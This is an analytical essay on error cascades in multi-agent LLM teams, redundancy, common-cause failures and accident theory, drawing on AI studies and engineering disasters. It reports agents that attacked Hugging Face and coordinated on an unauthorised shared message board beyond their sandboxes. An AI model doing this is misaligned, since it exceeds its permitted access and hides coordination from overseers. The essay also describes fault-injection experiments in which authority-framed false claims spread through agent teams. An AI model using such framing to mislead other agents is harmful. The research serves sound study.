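The largest collection of such failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which is based on 1,642 traces (complete logs of what the agents in a team wrote and did) from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and general office-style work. The seven systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

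Six experts first read about 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure. Three annotators then labelled samples independently until they largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human experts was somewhat lower, at 0.77. The table shows the most common types in each of the three groups of failures.

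| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

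Less than a tenth of these are plainly faulty hand-overs, in which an agent proceeds on a wrong assumption, ignores another agent's input or withholds information. In one case of withheld information, an agent that operated a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username needed. The supervisor didn't ask, and the team kept trying to log in until the task failed. The most common type in the middle group, a mismatch between reasoning and action, could just as well happen to an agent working alone.

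The failures of checking may matter more for cascades, because each is a missed chance to stop an error from spreading. In one trace, a team of agents wrote a chess program that didn't work. Its reviewers confirmed that the code compiled, but no agent tested it against the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which a team had to estimate a probability. The first stage found very little evidence, the later stages didn't check how much there was, and the team gave a confident answer. In another case, agents criticised each other's estimates until the agent that had been right adopted the majority's view.

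Cemri and colleagues classified failures but didn't trace how one led to the next, so their percentages don't measure how often errors spread. The labels are also less certain than the kappa values suggest. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several language models disagreed about the cause of the same failed run. It also reports that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal.

Most of the traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models. Newer ones probably repeat steps less often and are better at recognising when they have finished. Cemri and colleagues don't expect better models alone to solve the problem. Their best evidence is that one team of agents had a 15.6% rise in its success rate when they added a check on the overall goal and kept the same model. This result shows that design matters, but leaves open how the same team would perform with a much better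 model.

### Which team structures contain errors

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, deliberately made one agent in a team faulty and measured how much worse the team performed. They tested six existing systems, two with each of three team structures. In a linear team, messages travel in one direction. In a flat team, the agents discuss the task as equals, and in a hierarchical team, some agents discuss it and another ranks above them.

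The researchers created the faulty agent either by rewriting its role description so that it would make subtle mistakes or by intercepting its messages and putting errors into a fifth of the lines. On average, performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat teams and 23.7% in the linear ones. The type of task mattered about as much. Performance fell by 22.6% in programming, because one wrong line can break a program, but by only 4.7% in translation.

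The result doesn't establish that a team needs a higher-level agent, because the faulty agent's job differed between structures. In both linear teams it wrote the code, and a tester had the last word. In one of the hierarchical teams it was one of two debaters, so the judge always had another answer to compare. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of the answer. A second version may therefore be what protects the team, and there may be ways to provide one without a hierarchy.

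#### A second path for the evidence

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) supports that reading, although its results seem at first to contradict Huang's. The experiment damaged messages between agents and compared sequential, hierarchical and flat teams on the same tasks. The flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with damaged messages, while the sequential and hierarchical teams succeeded in only about 3%. The hierarchical teams had a single path for the evidence that later agents needed. The flat teams also had a second, direct path, so a fault on the first left a good copy on the second. If the evidence was wrong before the paths divided, both carried the same error.

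The extra path mainly prevented failures that the system detected. The last column of the next table multiplies the two before it.

| Structure | Damaged runs that failed | Share of those failures that were silent | Silent failures as a share of all damaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 94.6% | 18.6% | 17.6% |
| Hierarchical | 94.7% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Flat | 32.1% | 51.6% | 16.6% |

A team with a second path failed a third as often as the others but gave undetected wrong results at almost the same rate. Like a car's tracker, an agent can react to a missing message but has no reason to doubt a well-formed false one, even if its second source has the right answer.

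#### The figure of 17.2

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. The tools and instructions were the same throughout, and a team had no larger a total computing budget than a single agent. The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4.

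| Structure | Exchange of text | Amplification measured in the traces | Tasks solved | Failure rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | None | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | None; a program joins the answers at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Every agent debates with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | Through a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
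| Hybrid | Through a coordinator, with some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused in the traces, not of how many more wrong answers the team gave. Independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent (last column, calculated from the average success rates). Kim and colleagues put this task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3.

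Independent agents never read each other's text, so the 17.2 figure doesn't measure a cascade between agents either. Their mistakes go straight into the joint answer because nothing compares one agent's work with another's. The system fails to mask errors, and a coordinator helps by making that comparison. It reduced the share of errors in which an agent overlooked something already established from between 16% and 25% for a single agent to 8.3%.

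Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of error amplification on performance after controlling for other features of the teams. The test was weak, though, because they measured amplification only once for each team structure, so the 260 results shared just five amplification values.

Extra channels also brought new errors. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents accounted for 1.8% in centralised teams but 12.4% in hybrid ones, which have the most ways to exchange messages. The task mattered even more. A centralised team did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents can study different documents at the same time, but 50% worse at a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. Some of that loss came from using part of a fixed budget on messages and needn't involve errors that spread.

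#### How far the older results still apply

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on small sets of tasks, including 50 mathematics questions and 80 comparisons of answers, so their exact percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. The strongest models in Kim's study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are more recent, but newer models have overtaken them too. Kim and colleagues found that a team of agents rarely helps once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, so the benefit of a team on any given task may shrink as models improve.

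Better models don't always make a team more resilient, because a more capable model can be better both at noticing errors and at producing errors that others don't notice. In Huang's tests, errors inserted into messages did slightly less harm with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 (a drop of 11.3% against 12.1%). But when the researchers told an agent to make subtle mistakes, the drop was larger with GPT-4o (18.2%) than with GPT-3.5 (11.4%), because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction.

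Errors can also improve performance. Inserting them into a debate between GPT-3.5 agents raised the agents' scores on one task by up to 12.1%, possibly because the mistakes made the other agents check more carefully.

### Following one claim through a team

The experiments on structure measured the team's final performance, whereas Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim from agent to agent. They told the first agent in a team that a data source had moved, a claim that was plausible but out of date. At each step they counted the agents that repeated the claim or relied on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it.

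In five of six frameworks, the claim eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In teams arranged as a chain, it spread one agent at a time. In teams with a central agent, the share of agents it had reached jumped as soon as the central agent adopted it. Where all agents could read each other's messages, it reached everyone in three steps or fewer.

In two frameworks with a central agent, a claim that started with that agent reached all the others. A claim that started with an outer agent reached only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the central agent usually didn't adopt it and the outer agents had no other way to pass it on.

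These results show how a claim spreads once an agent has firmly accepted it. They are weaker evidence of how easily an agent comes to accept one, because Xie and colleagues put the claim in the first agent's system instructions, the part of the input that models are trained to give the most weight. In a separate test, they inserted false claims as ordinary messages. A plainly worded claim reached the team's final product in at most 12% of runs in nearly every setting, although the rate was 47% for one framework on logic and calculation problems.

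When the same kind of claim appeared to come from an authority or to concern an urgent security problem, it reached the final product much more often, in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, even though the connections between the agents hadn't changed. The agents checked plain claims fairly well but trusted official-looking ones. False statements that agents produce by accident probably spread at a rate between the two.

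Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at the second step, the agents had produced one round of work based on the false claim, compared with 3.9 rounds when they waited until the sixth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because more bad work will accumulate before a later correction even if that correction is just as easy to make.

#### Errors that fade

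A different experiment found that errors shrank along the chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of agents answer questions from ten fields, with each agent improving on the earlier answers. They ran 500 chains using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third.

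Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which is odd if the later agents were correcting mistakes. The hallucination score depends partly on how closely each statement resembles a list of reference facts, so the later answers may have become blander without becoming more correct. Even so, errors did not appear to grow from agent to agent in this experiment.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Every agent in Jamshidi's chains saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and could compare a claim about, for example, photosynthesis with what it had learned in training. But a model can't learn from training whether a particular company has moved its data. The deleted archive is a case of this kind, as are many of the things agents tell each other at work. Even when an agent can check a claim against its own knowledge, the check is weaker if all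 the agents use the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a message spreads like an infection

A false claim can spread by accident when other agents reuse it. An attacker can also write a message that agents are more likely to accept and repeat, or one that prompts each agent to pass it on. The spread then resembles that of an infectious disease and can be described by the same number, *R*, which here is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects.

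Suppose that each affected agent writes to five others, and each of those accepts the message with a probability of 0.3. Then

R = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

One affected agent leads on average to 1.5 more, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth generation has about 58. If the probability of acceptance is 0.16, R is 0.8 and each generation is smaller than the last. The whole outbreak then averages

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents

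including the first. Above 1 the spread tends to grow, and below 1 it dies out. Chance still matters at the start. With an R of 1.5 in this example, the message dies out by itself about a third of the time, because the first few agents happen to reject it.

Xie and colleagues estimate R for a team of agents as

R ≈ β × ρ / δ

where *β* is the probability that an affected agent persuades a listener in one round, *δ* is the probability that an affected agent drops the claim in one round, and *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. If everyone in a team of *n* agents hears everyone else, ρ is n − 1. Dividing by δ accounts for the number of rounds in which an agent stays affected and can go on persuading others.

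For teams in which all the agents talk to each other, the values that best fitted the experiment were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a team of five, that would give

R ≈ 0.37 × 4 / 0.025 ≈ 59

The figure means that the claim reaches everyone quickly and stays, not that one agent affects 59 others, since the team has only five. It is this high mostly because δ is tiny, meaning that the agents hardly ever gave up the claim once they had adopted it. But even if every agent dropped the claim after a single round, R would be about 1.5. It would fall below 1 only if the agents also became less willing to accept the claim or heard from fewer others.

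R has an important limit as a guide to safety, because it measures how widely a message spreads and ignores which agents it reaches. In the storage example, each agent passes its text to only one other, so R can never exceed 1. If each hand-over passes on a false statement with a probability of 0.9, R is at most 0.9 and the spread is bound to die out. Yet the statement still reaches the agent that can delete files with a probability of

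0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

This is the multiplication of error permeabilities again. R is probably more useful for a large population of agents that write to one another, while the probability that an error reaches the last agent matters more for a short chain that ends in an irreversible action.

Both calculations also require an accurate list of the connections. Such a list can be wrong, as it was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which should have kept them apart, so anyone calculating R from the intended design would have put it at zero. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had been coordinating on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

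## Redundancy, shared causes and whether accidents are inevitable

Like OpenAI's supposedly separate agents, a machine's main and backup units may have more in common than their designers assumed.

Redundancy means giving a system more units than it needs, so that another can do the job if one fails. Suppose each of two units has a probability of 0.01 of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

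0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Adding an ordinary second unit therefore makes a complete loss a hundred times rarer, which would be very hard to achieve by improving a single unit. A third unit reduces the chance of a complete loss to one in a million.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share *b* of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units at once. If each unit fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is

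bp + ((1 − b)p)²

where bp is the contribution of shared causes and the rest comes from separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, this gives

0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

or about eleven times the figure for independent units. Nearly all of it comes from shared causes, although these account for only a tenth of each unit's failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
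|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When shared causes account for 10% of each unit's failures, adding a third unit hardly helps, because those causes disable it too. Making each unit half as likely to fail would roughly halve the risk of joint failure, and reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 10% to 1% would cut that risk by more than four fifths.

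The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only some of the units. The value of b is also hard to measure because joint failures are rare, but without an estimate of it, nobody can say how much safety a backup adds.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran all the time so that the main computer could switch to the backup if the active one failed. They had identical hardware and software.

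One routine in that software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because the older Ariane 4 had needed it to. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and a number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The software was designed to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit did the same in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later.

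For this error, b was 1, because two copies of a program that receive nearly the same measurements will make the same mistake at nearly the same time.

The common-cause failure then started a cascade. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

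The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributes the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. If a chip in one unit breaks, switching that unit off is sensible because the other unit's chip is probably fine. On Ariane 501, the rule switched off two units that the Board calls "still healthy". The Board recommends, among other things, never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate.

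Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units against that trajectory. According to the Board, such a test would have exposed the problem.

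### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An obvious response is to write the backup's software separately. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Designers hope the teams will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

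Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 joint failures.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. As far as anyone knows, the students hadn't copied from each other, and the common faults the researchers first examined all appeared at both universities. The students probably made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

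Algirdas Avižienis, the lead author of the fault taxonomy described earlier, and his former students objected that the programming process had been too casual. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own studies for which failure rates were available. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

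The same reply also reports a result in favour of N-version programming. A single program failed on average in 0.0007 of cases and a majority of three failed in 0.00004, so voting made failure about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failure more than 600 times rarer. In the beta-factor model, b was roughly 0.06, which is small but enough to remove most of the expected benefit.

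The experiment used short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, and a single problem. Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to others. Testing independence directly would also be impractical for the most critical software. Checking that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would mean running them for more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such levels of reliability.

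A backup can be useful for detecting errors even if it can't supply the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. Because the railway had a safe state, the system only had to detect that one program was wrong. It would still miss an identical mistake in both programs.

### Different AI models, the same mistakes

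For a long time, cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Developers also use several models to check each other's answers. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, while random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from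 different companies.

This affects reviewers in agent teams. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. It also marked down better models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Comparing shared errors with random choice can overstate how closely models' failures are linked, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Shared failure was still well above 0 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

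They also looked for pairs of models that fail more independently. They measured how much smaller each pair's answers to open-ended prompts became when compressed together, which reveals shared patterns in the text. Shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. It barely changed with differences in meaning (0.141 against 0.139). Choosing models with less similar text patterns might make a backup more useful, but the relationship is modest, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents with tools.

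Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right on only 75% of questions, their majority vote would be right on about 98%.

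*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. When *n* forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For three forecasters, the fraction of variance that remains is 0.85 at a correlation of 0.77 and 0.47 at a correlation of 0.2. Asking all three models therefore removes about 15% of the variance, while asking three people would remove about half. The comparison is approximate because the human figures come from other questions.

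These studies measured answers to questions, so they don't show how often two perception systems in a car miss the same pedestrian. Physically different sensors probably share fewer errors than two language models do, although the altered traffic cone described earlier fooled a camera and a lidar together.

### Does redundancy cause accidents?

A backup that shares a flaw with the main component may be useless, but UNIDIR goes further, claiming that redundancy causes accidents. Every extra part can fail or interact with the others unexpectedly, and it makes the system harder for operators to understand. People may also take more risks if they believe a backup will protect them.

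UNIDIR's main example is the autopilot, which has contributed to accidents even while working correctly, because the controls were confusing, crews were distracted or pilots misunderstood what it was doing. But an autopilot mostly takes over a pilot's work, so these accidents are better evidence about automation than about spare units.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 began when two redundant copies of the same program interfered with each other, which couldn't have happened with a single copy.

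Another example is the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that turned suddenly and collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a navigation system whose backup mode allowed several stations on the ship to take over the steering. This could be useful if one station failed, but the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The captain had grown used to running the system in backup mode, which also removed some of its safeguards.

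Redundancy can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Suppose a car has two independent detectors, each of which misses one obstacle in 100 and raises a false alarm every 10,000 kilometres. If either can trigger the brakes, the car misses only one obstacle in 10,000 but brakes needlessly every 5,000 kilometres. If both have to agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but the car misses one obstacle in 50.

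A backup is most likely to do more harm than good in a system that is already very reliable. In the beta-factor example, a second unit reduced the risk of losing the function from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 930. The mechanism that connects the units would have to cause a failure on nearly 1% of trips to cancel that gain. But if a single unit fails only once in 10,000 trips, a connecting mechanism that causes a failure just as often would more than cancel the gain from adding a second unit.

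UNIDIR is right that redundancy can cause accidents, but it gives no evidence that backups cause more accidents than they prevent. The Boeing 737 MAX is a strong case for redundancy, because MCAS relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

UNIDIR also states that accidents are "inevitable" in complex, tightly coupled systems, a conclusion it takes from Perrow's normal accident theory. According to the opposing view, high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can operate hazardous technology extremely safely. UNIDIR reproduces a comparison of the two theories from *The Limits of Safety*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, and the table restates its main points.

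| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can organisations prevent serious accidents? | Yes, with good design and management | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| How important is safety? | It is the top priority | It competes with other goals |
| What does redundancy do? | It can make a reliable system from unreliable parts | It often causes accidents |
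| Who should make decisions? | People on the spot, who can respond quickly | Complexity needs local decisions, but tight coupling needs central ones |
| Does training help? | Constant practice keeps operations safe | Nobody can train for what nobody has imagined |
| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error and simulation | Blame and false reports get in the way |

The best evidence for high reliability theory comes from organisations that have fewer accidents than their work would lead one to expect. UNIDIR's examples include aircraft carriers, which launch and land jets on a crowded deck, and air traffic control, which handles thousands of flights that can't stop and wait. Staff in these organisations constantly look for small failures that could grow. Ding explains that researchers in this tradition answer the dilemma about who should make decisions by describing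 organisations that centralise authority in some situations and leave it to experienced people on the spot in others.

Normal accident theory is most convincing about combinations that nobody has seen before. Staff can't practise for two trivial faults that nobody knows are connected, as they can for an engine fire. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. Testing each radar separately could miss the problem. The system contributed to shooting down an American fighter jet.

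Sagan's point about competing goals also seems right. UNIDIR gives the example of nuclear forces, which must be safe from accidental launch but also ready to launch at very short notice. Training cannot remove the conflict between those two requirements.

High reliability theory is harder to apply to machines that act alone. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators can do much for a weapon they can't observe or direct, but the organisation that develops and maintains the machine could still have such a culture. A company with thousands of driverless cars can record every near miss and update all its cars in response, collecting experience faster than any aircraft carrier can. However, an update could also give every car the same new flaw.

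Normal accident theory and high reliability theory can each explain almost any safety record. Supporters of the first can say that a plant without accidents has been lucky so far, while supporters of the second can say that a plant with an accident wasn't properly run. To test the theories against each other, researchers would have to classify systems and organisations before knowing which ones had accidents.

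### Two objections to Perrow's categories

Classifying systems in advance is difficult because Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, an objection associated with the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins. For example, one engineer might call a delivery drone loosely coupled because it can hover while it waits for instructions, while another might call it tightly coupled because its battery lasts only ten minutes. Both views are reasonable, but if the drone crashes, the second will seem obviously correct.

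Coupling is easier to measure than interactive complexity. The formula for the warehouse robot and the car gives the slack in seconds, at least when the obstacle and speed are known. Interactive complexity has no similar measure, because nobody can count interactions that nobody knows about.

The other objection, from Dulac, Marais and Leveson, is that safety and component reliability are different properties. A car that often fails to start is unreliable but safe. The Ariane units were in working order and did what their specification required, yet the rocket exploded. Theorists who attribute accidents to failed parts, and disagree about whether redundant parts help, can miss accidents of this kind.

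This objection weakens the case for redundancy as a general remedy more than it weakens Perrow's theory. Perrow was also interested in how parts interact, and an unsafe interaction between working parts is close to what he meant by complexity. But the objection implies that designers can do more to prevent accidents than his theory suggests. If the cause is a requirement that nobody questioned, such as running the alignment routine after lift-off, someone could have found and removed it.

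### Ding's study of military software

Ding argues that both theories start too late, when armed forces are already using a system, and leave out the years when officials and contractors decide what the software will do. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test the system in that order. The people who will operate it see it near the end, when changing the design is expensive.

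According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways. Displays may be confusing, developers may miss dangers that users would have noticed, and testers may find dangers only when it's too late to fix them.

He examines four cases by process tracing, which follows a sequence of events and checks which theory's predictions match the evidence. He chose three accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories, which makes the test harder for his own theory. His sources include declassified documents and interviews with people who built and tested the systems.

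| Case | What happened | What Ding traces to development |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | The display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot, 2003 | Missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people, and targeted a third | Known problems in telling friend from foe remained unsolved |
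| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The ship hit a tanker, killing ten sailors | Designers introduced touch screens without consulting the Navy's own specialists in human factors |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Planning software coped with the evacuation of more than 120,000 people | Developers worked closely with users and fixed problems within hours |

The Vincennes case shows the mechanism most clearly. The ship's computer had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. To tell whether it was climbing or descending, they had to subtract altitudes from different moments themselves, in the middle of a fight. During the system's development in the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had argued for displaying the rate of change in altitude, but he lost the argument. The Navy's 153-page report mentions the ship's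 captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the system.

The Patriot's false tracks fit normal accident theory, and the crew of the McCain was tired and poorly trained, as high reliability theory would predict. Ding doesn't reject these older theories, but he suggests that the way armed forces buy software may explain why they end up with complex, tightly coupled systems.

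The study has limits, some of which Ding acknowledges. All four cases are American, and several causes overlap in each. The successful case lasted only 17 days and involved a planning tool, whose failure would have had different consequences from a missile battery's. He also thinks that continuous changes may not suit nuclear command systems.

The choice of cases is a larger problem. If nearly all American military software of the period followed the waterfall model, it would precede nearly every success as well as nearly every accident. Ding explains well how late feedback contributed to three accidents, but measuring how much it raised the risk would require comparing accident rates across many systems, some developed with the waterfall model and some without it.

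Frequent changes also have drawbacks, because developers have to retest the whole chain after each one. But the Ariane failure supports Ding's emphasis on early decisions, even though it did not involve displays or users. The decisive mistake, made years before launch, was leaving the new trajectory out of the specification.

### Sooner or later, or often?

When UNIDIR calls accidents inevitable, the word could mean that one will happen eventually or that many will happen soon. If a machine has a probability *q* of a serious accident in any year, the probability of at least one in *n* years is

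1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The probability of at least one accident approaches 1 as n grows, for any fixed q above zero. In this sense, accidents are also inevitable with bicycles and lifts, whether they happen often or rarely.

Suppose that q is 1 in 10,000. A single machine has a 0.3% chance of an accident in 30 years, so its owner will probably never see one. For a group of 1,000 equally safe machines, the chance of at least one accident in the same period is 95%. An operator of 100,000 such machines should expect about ten accidents every year.

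UNIDIR uses both meanings. It calls accidents inevitable in one place and says in another that complexity and coupling "periodically" lead to them. The second claim implies a rate, but UNIDIR never estimates one. Perrow thought system accidents were rare. Inevitability alone therefore can't justify the ban on autonomous weapons that UNIDIR discusses. The case for a ban also requires the claim that accidents would be too frequent or too severe to accept. Even one accident in a thousand years might be too many for nuclear weapons, but the acceptable rate is much higher for a drone that inspects bridges.

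A good safety record is also only limited evidence that a system is safe. A system with a 1% risk of an accident on each mission still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 missions without one. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 missions without an accident.

Shared causes make records even harder to interpret. Imagine two fleets of 100,000 cars. In one, crashes happen independently, about ten a year. The other has a flaw in the software its cars share that does nothing for 1,000 years on average and then makes 10,000 cars crash on the same day. Both fleets average ten crashes a year, but after 30 years the second would most likely have had no crashes.

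## Ways to stop a cascade

A good record doesn't rule out a shared flaw, so designers also build in defences against errors they didn't predict. An error that begins at a sensor may be stopped by a check on the reading, a planner that allows for uncertainty, a backup controller, an automatic halt or, finally, a person. Each defence requires time, capacity or money, and each can let errors through.

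### Plausibility checks and timeouts

A plausibility check compares a value with what is physically possible or with other readings. If a wheel sensor in a city car reports 400 km/h, the software can discard the reading and use the last good one. The old value is a fair substitute only for a short time, so engineers have to decide how long the software can use it.

A check of this kind failed on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes the sequence. At 37,000 feet, one of the three units that measure the aircraft's motion and the air around it began sending spikes of incorrect data, including false angle-of-attack readings marked as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to those readings by pushing the nose down. The command lasted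 less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The computers compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If the angle from unit 1 or 2 differed significantly from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against isolated spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could reach the controls because it arrived just as the remembered value expired.

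Airbus had reviewed, analysed and simulated the system in 1991 and 1992, but hadn't fully considered what frequent spikes would do. More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. The unit's fault had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and it led to a nose-down command only once in 28 million flight hours. The certification rules allowed that rate for an accident of this severity.

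Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that wrong data from any single unit can't affect it (ATSB, 2011). One simple way to do this is to use the middle of three readings. If the units report 2, 50 and 2 degrees, the average of the first two is 26, but the middle value is 2, however often the spike returns. The method fails if two sensors freeze at the same wrong angle, because the middle value is then that angle.

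Components can use timeouts to detect late data, just as they use plausibility checks to detect wrong data. If nothing arrives within a set period, the receiving component assumes that the sender has failed. The motorway car described earlier had two thirds of a second of slack. A timeout of half a second would use three quarters of that before the car began to respond, but a timeout of a tenth of a second might trigger whenever one image arrived slightly late.

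### Passing uncertainty forward

A component's output can look plausible even when it is uncertain. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposes that each component measure how uncertain its output is and pass that estimate on, so that later stages can allow for it.

Suppose a car's tracker places a pedestrian 1.5 metres outside the car's path, walking parallel to it. The typical error is 0.3 metres in her position and 0.5 metres per second in her sideways speed. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in her predicted position after *t* seconds is

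√(0.3² + (0.5 × t)²)

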